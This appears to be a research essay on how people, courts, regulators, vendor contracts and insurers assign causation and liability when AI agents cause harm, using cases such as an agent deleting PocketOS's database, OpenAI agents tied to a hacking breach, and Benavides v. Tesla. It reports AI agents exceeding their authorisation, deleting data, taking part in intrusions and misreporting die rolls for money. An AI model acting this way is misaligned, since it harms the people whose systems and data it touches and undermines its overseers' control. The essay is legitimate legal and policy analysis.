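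A review can also test counterfactuals that other people only imagine. In the same kind of test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The first result is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. The second is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already studied the incident by August.

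The changes an organisation makes after an incident can be more informative than its statements about blame. Amazon attributed the December outage to user error, but afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems. The Decoder saw a tension between this requirement and the official explanation. The two are compatible, since peer review is a sensible protection against user error, but the change suggests that Amazon also saw the missing check as part of the problem. In Yue's case, the agent saved her rule in a memory file that survives compaction, which addresses the lost instruction but not user overconfidence.

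## Will courts and regulators judge as ordinary people do?

A court has to decide who pays and a regulator has to decide whose conduct to punish, so neither can only list contributing factors, as a company reviewing an outage can. Their rules draw on some of the same considerations that influenced participants in the experiments, such as whether an act was wrong and whether anyone could have foreseen the result. But many participants held the AI itself responsible, which the rules do not allow.

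### From the but-for test to proximate cause

Most lawsuits over accidental harm in the United States and England are negligence claims. The injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Causation has two parts, factual cause and proximate cause. Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test. Proximate cause concerns whether the careless act and the harm are closely enough connected to justify liability.

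A torts text on Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who is speeding when a boulder falls on the car and injures a passenger. The boulder would have missed a slower car, so the speeding was a but-for cause. But the driver generally isn't liable, because speeding is careless for making collisions more likely, and it doesn't make boulders more likely to fall. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, likewise limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

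Courts often express this limit in terms of foreseeability, and the harm usually has to be foreseeable only in general terms. In one American case, the defendant had left residue in an oil tank, which exploded when lightning struck it. The lightning was unforeseeable, but an explosion was the obvious danger, so the defendant was liable. By the same reasoning, if a company leaves a powerful token where an AI agent can read it, it is probably enough that data loss was a foreseeable result of misusing the token, even if the exact sequence of events was not foreseeable.

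A defendant can also argue that a later event was a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability altogether. Causal superseding in the experiments had a much smaller effect, with one person's breach lowering another's rating by only a point or two. If a car rental business sued PocketOS over its lost weekend, PocketOS might argue that the agent's deletion request was a superseding cause.

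### Common sense in the courtroom

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts mostly follow common sense about causes. People treat an abnormal event as the cause and normal conditions as background. They also treat a free, deliberate human act as a cause in its own right, and they usually don't trace responsibility back beyond it. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) illustrates this second principle with an example in which someone tosses a cigarette into brambles and another person pours petrol on the smouldering spot. The person who poured the petrol is the cause of the fire.

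An AI agent's request to delete a database is not a human act, so the second principle gives no reason to stop tracing the cause at the agent. The first principle might give one if the request was abnormal enough. Hart and Honoré thought that extraordinary events could break a causal chain, and an unforeseeable act by an animal would be an example. But overreach is getting harder to describe as extraordinary. Zhang and colleagues found it in about a fifth of runs, although they had designed the tasks to tempt the agents.

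Hart and Honoré also recognised that people can be liable for giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator was liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. A stray token is similar, because the main reason to restrict it is that a person or program might use it for the wrong purpose.

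### Do norms explain the doctrine?

Knobe and Shapiro think Hart and Honoré were right to link law with ordinary causal judgment, but wrong to describe that judgment as free of moral considerations. A doctor's ordinary carelessness doesn't relieve the person who caused the original injury of responsibility, but gross carelessness does. Hart and Honoré had to explain this by calling careless acts "non-voluntary" and gross carelessness contrary to human nature, when a simpler explanation is that gross carelessness is morally worse.

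Legal scholars have long disagreed about what judges do when they decide proximate cause. Formalists hold that judges find a causal fact and then base liability on it. Legal realists hold that judges first decide who should pay and then use the language of causation to justify the decision. Knobe and Shapiro propose that people first judge whether an act was wrong, that this judgment affects whether they see the act as the cause, and that the causal judgment then affects whether they think the person should be liable. The first moral judgment is about the act and the last is about who should pay, so the argument isn't circular.

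In their model, a later act supersedes an earlier one if both were necessary for the harm and the later act was more abnormal. If the two were about equally abnormal, the first party remains liable. These are some of the cases they discuss:

| First party's conduct | What happened next | Was the first party relieved of liability? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old | His mother hid it badly, and a child was shot after he found it | No |
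| A driver ran someone over and broke his hip | A doctor treated the fracture carelessly | No |
| A railway carelessly caused a worker's hernia | A surgeon confused him with another patient and operated on the wrong side | Yes |
| A town left a dangerous hole | Someone carelessly forced a person into it | No |
| A town left a dangerous hole | Someone pushed a person in on purpose | Yes |

The last two rows come from separate cases, but together they are close to a vignette experiment. Both cases involve a similar hole and a similar fall, and they differ mainly in how badly the second person behaved.

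The lightning case fits the model less well, because lightning is rarer than a dirty tank and yet didn't supersede the neglect. The model can account for this if wrongdoing matters more than rarity, which is plausible because Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule raised causal ratings about twice as much as being unlikely did.

The model also fits *Cook v. Minneapolis* (1898), an odd case in which either of two causes would have been enough. A fire that a railway had carelessly started joined another fire, and together they destroyed a building. The court did not hold the railway liable, because the other fire had a natural origin. This resembles abnormal deflation, in which people see a rule-breaker as less of a cause when the outcome would have happened anyway. The case is weak support, though, because Minnesota's supreme court declined to follow it in 1920, and the usual rule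 today is that each fire counts as a cause.

Knobe and Shapiro tested their model on cases in one leading textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*. They chose a book whose authors disagreed with them, which reduces the risk of picking convenient examples. But they judged for themselves how abnormal each act was, sometimes knowing how the court had ruled. A better test would have people who didn't know the rulings rate the acts. Knobe and Shapiro also allow for exceptions based on policy, such as an old New York rule that made someone who carelessly started a fire liable only for the first building it burned.

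A case in one of Knobe and Shapiro's footnotes seems to go against their model. In *Pittsburgh Reduction Co. v. Horton* (1908), a mother let her child play with a blasting cap, though neither of them knew what it was. The court found that her permission broke the causal chain, so the company that had originally owned the cap wasn't liable. Yet the mother's ignorant mistake hardly seems worse than letting a child get hold of explosives, and Knobe and Shapiro themselves say that sellers of dangerous objects remain liable when parents fail to discover the danger. If a court followed *Horton*, a cloud provider could escape liability because its customer had unknowingly given an agent a dangerous token. The air rifle case supports holding the provider liable, and seems the better guide when the provider's own design hid the danger.

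It is unclear whether the model applies to AI agents. If a forbidden deletion counts as an act, it may be more abnormal than storing a token carelessly, in which case the person who stored the token would escape liability. If the agent counts as equipment, the deletion is more like a malfunction. Participants in the wire experiments saw a misplaced part as more of a cause, but a court would be very unlikely to excuse a mechanic who fitted a brake badly just because the brake then failed.

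### What limits jurors' intuitions

Even if legal doctrine grew out of ordinary judgments, a juror today has less freedom than a participant in an experiment. The judge may reject a claim before trial and tells jurors what they have to decide. Under California's standard instructions, a defendant's negligence need only be a substantial factor in the harm, and the defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. This directly discourages jurors from picking a single cause, although instructions don't always change what jurors think.

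Precedent also limits what judges can do. *Proximate Cause Decoded*, a 2002 law review article, argues that proximate cause doctrine is much more regular than its reputation suggests, and that sorting cases into a few standard types lets one reliably predict how courts will decide them. This counts against the view that judges reach whatever result they like, but it is compatible with Knobe and Shapiro's view, because judges who shared a sense of what is abnormal would also decide cases in a regular way.

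Comparative fault may matter more than either. In most American states, jurors can divide fault by percentage, so they don't have to excuse one careless party to hold another responsible. This makes superseding causes less important, but it creates a different problem because percentages of fault must add up to a fixed total and causal ratings don't have to.

In the earlier worked example, a command and a grant of access each had a causal strength of 0.76 when both were allowed and 0.91 when both broke rules. If jurors converted those strengths into shares, each would get 50% in both cases, so the difference between 0.76 and 0.91 would be lost. Real jurors wouldn't do quite this, because they divide fault rather than causation, and a party that took reasonable care has no fault to divide. But no one can tell from a 50–50 verdict whether jurors saw both parties as major or minor causes.

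Researchers have run some mock-juror experiments on AI, mostly about medical advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly help the doctor. They therefore seemed to consider both what doctors normally do and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

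Participants in that experiment judged whether the doctor acted reasonably, which is a question about negligence. The experiment didn't test whether an AI's breach lowers jurors' ratings of the person who gave it access. Participants also judged alone after reading a short text, while real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. In the crash study by Stojilović and colleagues, more evidence changed people's judgments.

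### Instruction, access and approval in law

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. It has close counterparts to the three kinds of permission. Instruction corresponds to actual authority, which lets an employee do what they reasonably believe the employer wants, based on what the employer has told or shown them. An employee has apparent authority when the employer's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee may act. This is closer to access, because giving someone a company login or payment card can create that belief.

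Legal judgments can differ from ordinary ones. If a company tells its buyer not to spend more than $1,000 but lets suppliers think the limit is higher, a $5,000 order may still bind the company. If an AI agent placed such an order, the supplier would have no way of seeing the agent's private instructions, so it would be odd if those instructions released the company from the contract. But the contract is open to dispute when the supplier knows it is dealing with an AI agent and the order is strange enough to suggest a mistake.

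Approval before an act corresponds to express authority, and approval afterwards corresponds to ratification. Ratification generally doesn't bind someone who was unaware of important facts, which resembles how participants treated the doctor whose email system had deleted a warning. For example, a person who accepts an agent's report that it has "finished the update" hasn't necessarily ratified the deletion of thousands of records.

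Employers are also liable for harm that employees do within the scope of their jobs, often even when the employee broke an instruction. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, although the company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he had been doing its work. In the experiments, by contrast, a broken rule drew attention away from the other parties.

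These rules don't apply directly to AI agents. Under the Third Restatement of Agency, an agent must be a legal person, and computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. A court could still apply the employment rule by analogy. It would then ask whether the AI was carrying out its user's task when it caused the harm, and PocketOS's agent apparently was.

Without that analogy, a claim against the deployer would usually depend on negligence, or whether a reasonable company would have granted the access, stored the token where the deployer did or let the agent run unsupervised. Evidence that people approve many prompts without reading them could hurt a company that relied on approvals as its only safeguard. But negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses, so disputes like the one between PocketOS and its suppliers may depend mainly on their contracts, which can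 limit what a supplier owes.

A claim against a developer can also allege a product defect. American law distinguishes products that depart from their intended design, products with an unsafe design, and products with inadequate warnings. A departure from the intended design closely resembles a broken norm of function, but an unsafe design does not, because a product can work exactly as designed and still be defective if a safer design was reasonably available. Railway's immediate deletion through the API, for example, worked as designed. American courts haven't settled whether software in general, including a service like Railway's, counts as a "product".

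### Why an AI can't take a share of the liability

Participants in the first bank-hacking experiment blamed the AI more than its user, but no court can order an AI to pay damages. An AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing. If the court finds no person or organisation liable, the victim bears the loss.

Making AI systems legal persons wouldn't solve this by itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous robots, but the EU never adopted it. An electronic person could pay damages only if someone else gave it money or insurance. Its creators might then benefit if victims could sue it instead of them, especially if it had few assets.

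Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved less than C$1,000 and a chatbot that could only answer questions.

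Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for the claim.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. Under AB 316, a developer can't argue that "the agent did it by itself", but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Those arguments can be hard to tell apart, so the law's effect will depend largely on how strictly judges separate them. A juror who sees the agent as the real cause might find the second argument persuasive because the agent acted by itself, which is the reasoning AB 316 is meant to exclude. Companies can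 also blame one another, so a case like PocketOS's could still become a dispute over who designed the token and who stored it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. For the harms it covers, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

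Under the directive, the maker's liability to the victim also isn't reduced when a third party's act contributes to the damage alongside a defect, although the maker may be able to recover money from the third party afterwards. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award. If an agent misuses a badly stored credential, the award could therefore depend on whether the victim or someone else stored it.

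But the directive would not have helped PocketOS, because it only lets individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might be able to claim, but a company that lost its booking system could not.

In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under such a rule, a model's overreach would be a reason to hold its developer liable rather than a defense. As of early December 2026, the bill is only a discussion draft, and its wording could change a great deal.

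### A driver, a carmaker and a jury

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest recent example of a jury dividing fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with the company's Autopilot system through Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

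Before the trial, Tesla told reporters that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and "was caused by a distracted driver", according to Fortune (2025). This is a clear example of causal selection, and it had worked for Tesla before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which the driver who sued had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. This time, the people suing were not responsible for the driving.

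Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case before trial. McGee admitted that he hadn't been driving safely, but she wrote that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that the claim about inadequate warnings survived partly because the risks might be hard to find in the car's touchscreen manual. The judge dismissed a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. The driver's understanding of the system, and how well its maker had informed him, therefore mattered in court much as they did in Kirfel and Lagnado's experiments on ignorance.

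In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette Law School comments that Tesla did show that the driver's distraction was a but-for cause, but that blaming the driver still failed as a strategy. Tesla owed more than $42 million for its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. By that arithmetic, the party with a third of the responsibility owed nearly three quarters of all the money that the jury awarded. (McGee had settled separately with the people who sued.)

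The jury's division of blame is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame a human driver more than a machine when both fail. But this is only one verdict, and the jury compared a driver with a company, not with a car. Autopilot is also a poor analogy for an agent that oversteps its instructions, since nobody claimed that it did something McGee had forbidden.

Judge Bloom declined to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but an appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

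The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that often supports businesses in court, told the appeals court that the punitive award against Tesla has no legal basis. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), its lawyer stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That alone proves little, because a company's conduct can deserve punishment even if someone else contributed more to a particular crash. Only the foundation's other argument, that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible, bears directly on punishment.

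### Regulators and the "tool" argument

Regulators often look at a company's practices over months or years, so they have less reason to focus on the last act before the harm. They still make causal claims in public. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to describing agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

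This is a good reply to a company that presents its agent as an independent wrongdoer. But it fits agents that follow instructions better than agents that exceed them, because a hammer can't act on its own. The hardest cases are those in which the agent did something nobody told it to do. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) gives a more specific version of his view, which is that developers should be liable for the harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. The developer would then be responsible because it set up a dangerous test, whether or not the agents stayed within their instructions.

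Ferguson had earlier opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible. Rytr's users would have had to choose to deceive someone, and Hart and Honoré thought that kind of free human act breaks a causal chain. No outside user makes that choice when a developer runs its own test.

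Ferguson's remarks are not a rule, and he said this was not the time for new laws. The FTC has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, though an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. With these logs, investigators could establish the permissions directly instead of inferring them from the agent's behaviour or its own account of what it did.

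Some laws are hard to apply to AI agents because they require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If a developer didn't intend a break-in and the agent isn't a person, nobody may have had the required intent, even if the agent's actions clearly caused the harm. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar doubts among experts about whether American law covers rogue agents, while the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

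California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack avoids this problem by focusing on the company's conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the main allegations are that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The complaint also alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27.

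*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. If a court agrees, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that its agents' behaviour was too abnormal for the company to be held responsible. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This appeal to a statistical norm could work against the company, because if unauthorised behaviour by agents is common across the industry, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

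The state's two claims treat causation differently. For the public-nuisance claim, the state has to connect OpenAI's conduct to a danger to the public. For the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, the state doesn't need to show which act caused the attack, because a misleading statement can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if no hack occurs. The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities.

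Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance among the claims. Negligence and strict product liability both require proof that the defendant's conduct or product caused an injury, so that case leaves more room to argue about what users did with ChatGPT's answers.

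## What do these judgments do to developers' and deployers' reasons to take care?

Courts and regulators usually act after the harm, but the prospect of paying for it also gives companies a reason to prevent it. In a 1987 book on accident law, the economist Steven Shavell asked which rules lead people to take the right amount of care. Economists define the right amount as the one that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents.

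*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to AI agents. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the loss under the rule may spend too little on prevention. Causal selection could have the same effect, because people who name one cause may not hold the other parties responsible.

### Two ways to prevent one deletion

Suppose a company deploys an AI agent that might delete its database, which would cost the company $1,000,000. The agent already shows an ordinary approval prompt. The developer could spend $5,000 a year to add a confirmation step that shows a person exactly what will be lost and waits for a reply. The deployer could spend $2,000 a year to narrow the permissions on the agent's credential. These figures are illustrative.

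| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of deletion | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer adds the confirmation step | $5,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Deployer narrows the credential | $2,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $7,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $8,000 |

Society does best with both precautions. If only one party were responsible, the total would remain at $10,000, because the other would have no reason to act.

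If the loss is split in fixed shares, one party takes care and the other relies on it, whatever the shares. Once the deployer has narrowed the credential, adding the confirmation step costs the developer $5,000 and reduces the expected loss by $7,000. The developer gets only its share of that reduction, so it must bear more than 71% of the loss for the step to be worthwhile. Once the developer has added the step, narrowing the credential costs the deployer $2,000 and reduces the expected loss by $4,000, so the deployer must bear more than 50%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split can give both parties enough reason to take care.

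A negligence rule can give both the developer and the deployer a reason to take care, because what each pays depends on what it did. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Omitting the confirmation step is careless under this test, so suppose a developer that omits it must pay for the whole loss and one that adds it pays nothing. The developer would expect to pay $8,000 a year without the step, so it spends $5,000 to add it. The deployer now bears any remaining loss. It can keep the broad credential and expect to lose $5,000 a year, or spend $2,000 to narrow it and expect to lose $1,000, so it narrows the credential. The two precautions and the remaining expected loss total $8,000.

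Now suppose courts treat a click on the ordinary prompt by a deployer's employee as a superseding cause. The developer never pays, so it drops the confirmation step. The deployer still narrows the credential, but now bears a yearly cost of $10,000 instead of $3,000. The developer saves $5,000 by making the deployer $7,000 worse off.

The developer will drop the step if it thinks a court would make it pay less than 62.5% of the time, because its expected bill is then below $5,000. If jurors divide the fault instead, it will drop the step if it expects to be given less than 62.5% of the fault for doing so. Tesla's 33% share in *Benavides* would be too small on its own to make a developer keep the step, but with punitive damages Tesla owed nearly twice the victims' total compensation. A developer that expected to pay at that rate would keep the step.

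### How much depends on the numbers

If the deletion cost more than about $1.2 million, the two thresholds would add up to less than 100%, and some split of the loss could give both parties enough reason to take care. If the same $5,000 paid for software that protected ten such companies, the developer would need to bear only about 7% of each loss to have reason to build it. Real safeguards fall between these two cases, because the developer can write the code once but every extra interruption annoys every customer.

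The negligence rule also assumes that a court can see what each party did and estimate what the precautions would have cost, so a party gains little from care it can't prove.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Blaming the AI itself would do little harm to developers' and deployers' incentives to take care if the AI's share of the blame all passed to the company behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested whether this happens with 199 American mock jurors, who each judged two of four stories. In one story, an AI system deletes business data from a shared server after the server's manager ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again without the AI.

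About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

When participants could no longer assign blame to the AI, the company did not receive the AI's whole share in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Part of that share went to the victim, the user or both. Some of this is arithmetic, because everyone's percentage rises if participants scale up the remaining shares to 100%. But in 27% of answers, the victim or user received more blame than this scaling would produce. Other participants did the opposite, including one who passed the AI's share to its maker on the grounds that a machine can't be held accountable.

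The researchers propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users, which would let a victim collect the full compensation from either. They argue this would give AI companies more reason to prevent harm. Joint and several liability would not help when the AI's share goes to the victim alone, as it did in 24% of those answers.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will eventually need to give AI agents incentives of their own, which would require identifying distinct agents with stable goals. Until then, any blame that people place on the AI instead of on a person or company gives nobody a reason to spend money on precautions.

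### What vendors' contracts do

Many disputes between a developer and its customers will depend on a contract agreed before the accident. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from the makers of nine AI coding tools. The policies usually give users rights in the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful, however much the agent did by itself.

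Newer terms mention agents' actions directly. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what "access, authority, and instructions" an agent gets and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. They must also set limits and review its actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them and have them acknowledge that these actions may not "operate as you intended". That wording seems broad enough to include overreach by the agent.

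Anthropic's consumer terms also limit what the company owes a user to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. A user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $120, however large the loss. In the example, a limit like this would have almost the same effect as treating the approval as a superseding cause, because the developer would pay very little whether or not it added the step.

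The limit in Anthropic's consumer terms applies only as far as the law permits. Businesses that build on Anthropic's models have separate terms, and a stranger harmed by an agent hasn't agreed to any of these terms. But the consumer terms also require users to indemnify Anthropic (cover its costs) if someone else sues over their use of the service, which protects Anthropic only as far as the user can pay.

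OpenAI in turn promises to indemnify its API and enterprise customers. Its service terms describe this only for claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property, so a customer couldn't rely on it if an agent deleted a database. The promise also lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This condition works like a small negligence rule, since customers keep their protection by taking care. A similar promise covering agents' actions could give both the developer and the customer a reason to prevent harm.

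*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares vendors' terms with their product documentation. Cursor's terms of August 2026 make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, and users who turn on automatic code execution accept all the risks, including data loss. Yet Cursor also offers a product that evaluates proposed code changes itself and can record its approval. The August 2026 terms are newer than the PocketOS deletion, so they don't show what PocketOS had agreed to.

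As Farrag and Saber point out, this isn't necessarily a contradiction, because people can remain responsible for a job they delegate. The bigger problem is proving that a user checked the work. The record of an approval looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgment, and nothing in the documentation Farrag and Saber collected shows that a user carried out the required check. A user who reads every change carefully may therefore look no better after an accident than one who read none.

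### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can weaken the deployer's incentive too. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the deployer gains nothing by narrowing the credential. But an insurer that checks credentials could offer a discount for narrow ones. With the confirmation step in place, a narrow credential reduces the insurer's expected payout by $4,000, so a $3,000 discount would leave both the insurer and the deployer better off.

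In 2026 insurers began to exclude AI losses instead of covering them by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) uses the term "silent AI" for the earlier situation, when ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January, the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced an optional exclusion, CG 40 47, for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons says insurers fear that a single AI error could produce thousands of claims at once.

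Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. In July, someone who helped write them couldn't say how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer interviewed for the article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for the risk instead.

The standard exclusion would also make little difference in a case like PocketOS's, because it applies to general liability policies, which already don't usually count electronic data as tangible property. The law firm Fenwick notes that companies have relied on cyber policies for data breaches involving AI, and on technology errors-and-omissions policies for software failures. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, adds that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruptions involving AI. Reuters'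 *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of their cyber policies, and that it is still unclear whether an autonomous AI counts as an attacker. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI risks.

The phrase "arising out of" makes payment depend on a causal judgment. A deployer with such an exclusion would want its insurer to attribute the loss to ordinary human error, but if it then sued the developer, it would want the court to see the agent as the cause. American courts often read the phrase broadly, so calling the accident "user error" may not persuade the insurer to pay.

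An exclusion restores the deployer's reason to take care only if the deployer has enough assets to lose. A start-up with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that. With the confirmation step in place, narrowing the credential would reduce its expected losses by only $800 a year, so it wouldn't spend the $2,000 to do it.

### Prompts and rules that protect their authors

No study seems to have measured whether companies change their safeguards when people change whom they blame. The incentives below follow from the economics and from the experiments on blame, but evidence that companies act on them is mostly indirect.

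Developers have an incentive to add prompts that do nothing except produce an approval. Suppose the agent had no ordinary prompt, and the developer could add one for $500. If the prompt prevented no deletions but led courts to blame the approver, the developer would avoid an expected bill of $8,000, but the total cost would rise by $500 to $10,500.

Kirfel and Lagnado's experiment with the unread email suggests that a prompt shifts the most blame onto approvers when it contains a warning they ignore. A developer that wanted to protect itself would therefore put the full warning in a prompt that few people read. Developers could also easily do this by accident, because tired approvers tend not to read prompts.

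There is no good evidence that developers do this on purpose. Many instead offer modes with fewer prompts. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's documentation describes its permission prompt as a key safety mechanism but also describes an "autopilot" mode that works without it. Making approvals optional suggests that companies don't mainly want to collect them. But Cursor doesn't need individual approvals, because its terms shift the risk to the user as soon as they turn on automatic execution.

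Written rules create a similar temptation for deployers, because when an agent breaks a rule, the decision to grant it access should look like less of a cause. A deployer could leave a broad credential in place, write "never delete anything" in the agent's instructions, and look better after a deletion than if it had written nothing. Nobody has tested whether people judge deployers this way. The rule may help the deployer less in court than in the press, because an employer can be liable even when an employee disobeys, and California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

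Rules can also prevent harm. Köbis and colleagues asked four language models to cheat for money and attached different warnings to the requests. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, which reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the newer agents tested by Zhang and colleagues also exceeded their authorisation at times. So a broken rule isn't evidence that whoever wrote it didn't mean it. It is more suspicious when the deployer could easily have enforced the rule in software and chose not to.

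### Calling the agent autonomous or a tool

A company can gain from describing the same product both as autonomous, which helps sell it, and as a tool, which puts the user in charge. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes and submits code changes by itself. The AI section of GitHub's terms for individual users doesn't contain the word "agent" or "autonomous", and refers only to output that the user must review, test and validate. The terms may just be out of date, and Farrag and Saber don't treat the mismatch as evidence of how GitHub behaves.

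After an accident, the most convenient description depends on a company's role. Railway wrote of a "rogue" AI and Amazon of "user error". Each phrase suited the company that used it, although both companies may have believed what they wrote.

Companies do seem to choose the description of AI that suits them, but there isn't much evidence that this helps them. Hou and colleagues found no effect of human-like language. The user was blamed less when the bank-hacking story split the AI in two, but that drop has another possible explanation.

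### Skipping tests

If courts and customers blame a developer as much for skipping tests as for ignoring test results, as Carro and Lagnado's participants seemed to, the developer can't reduce its blame by avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

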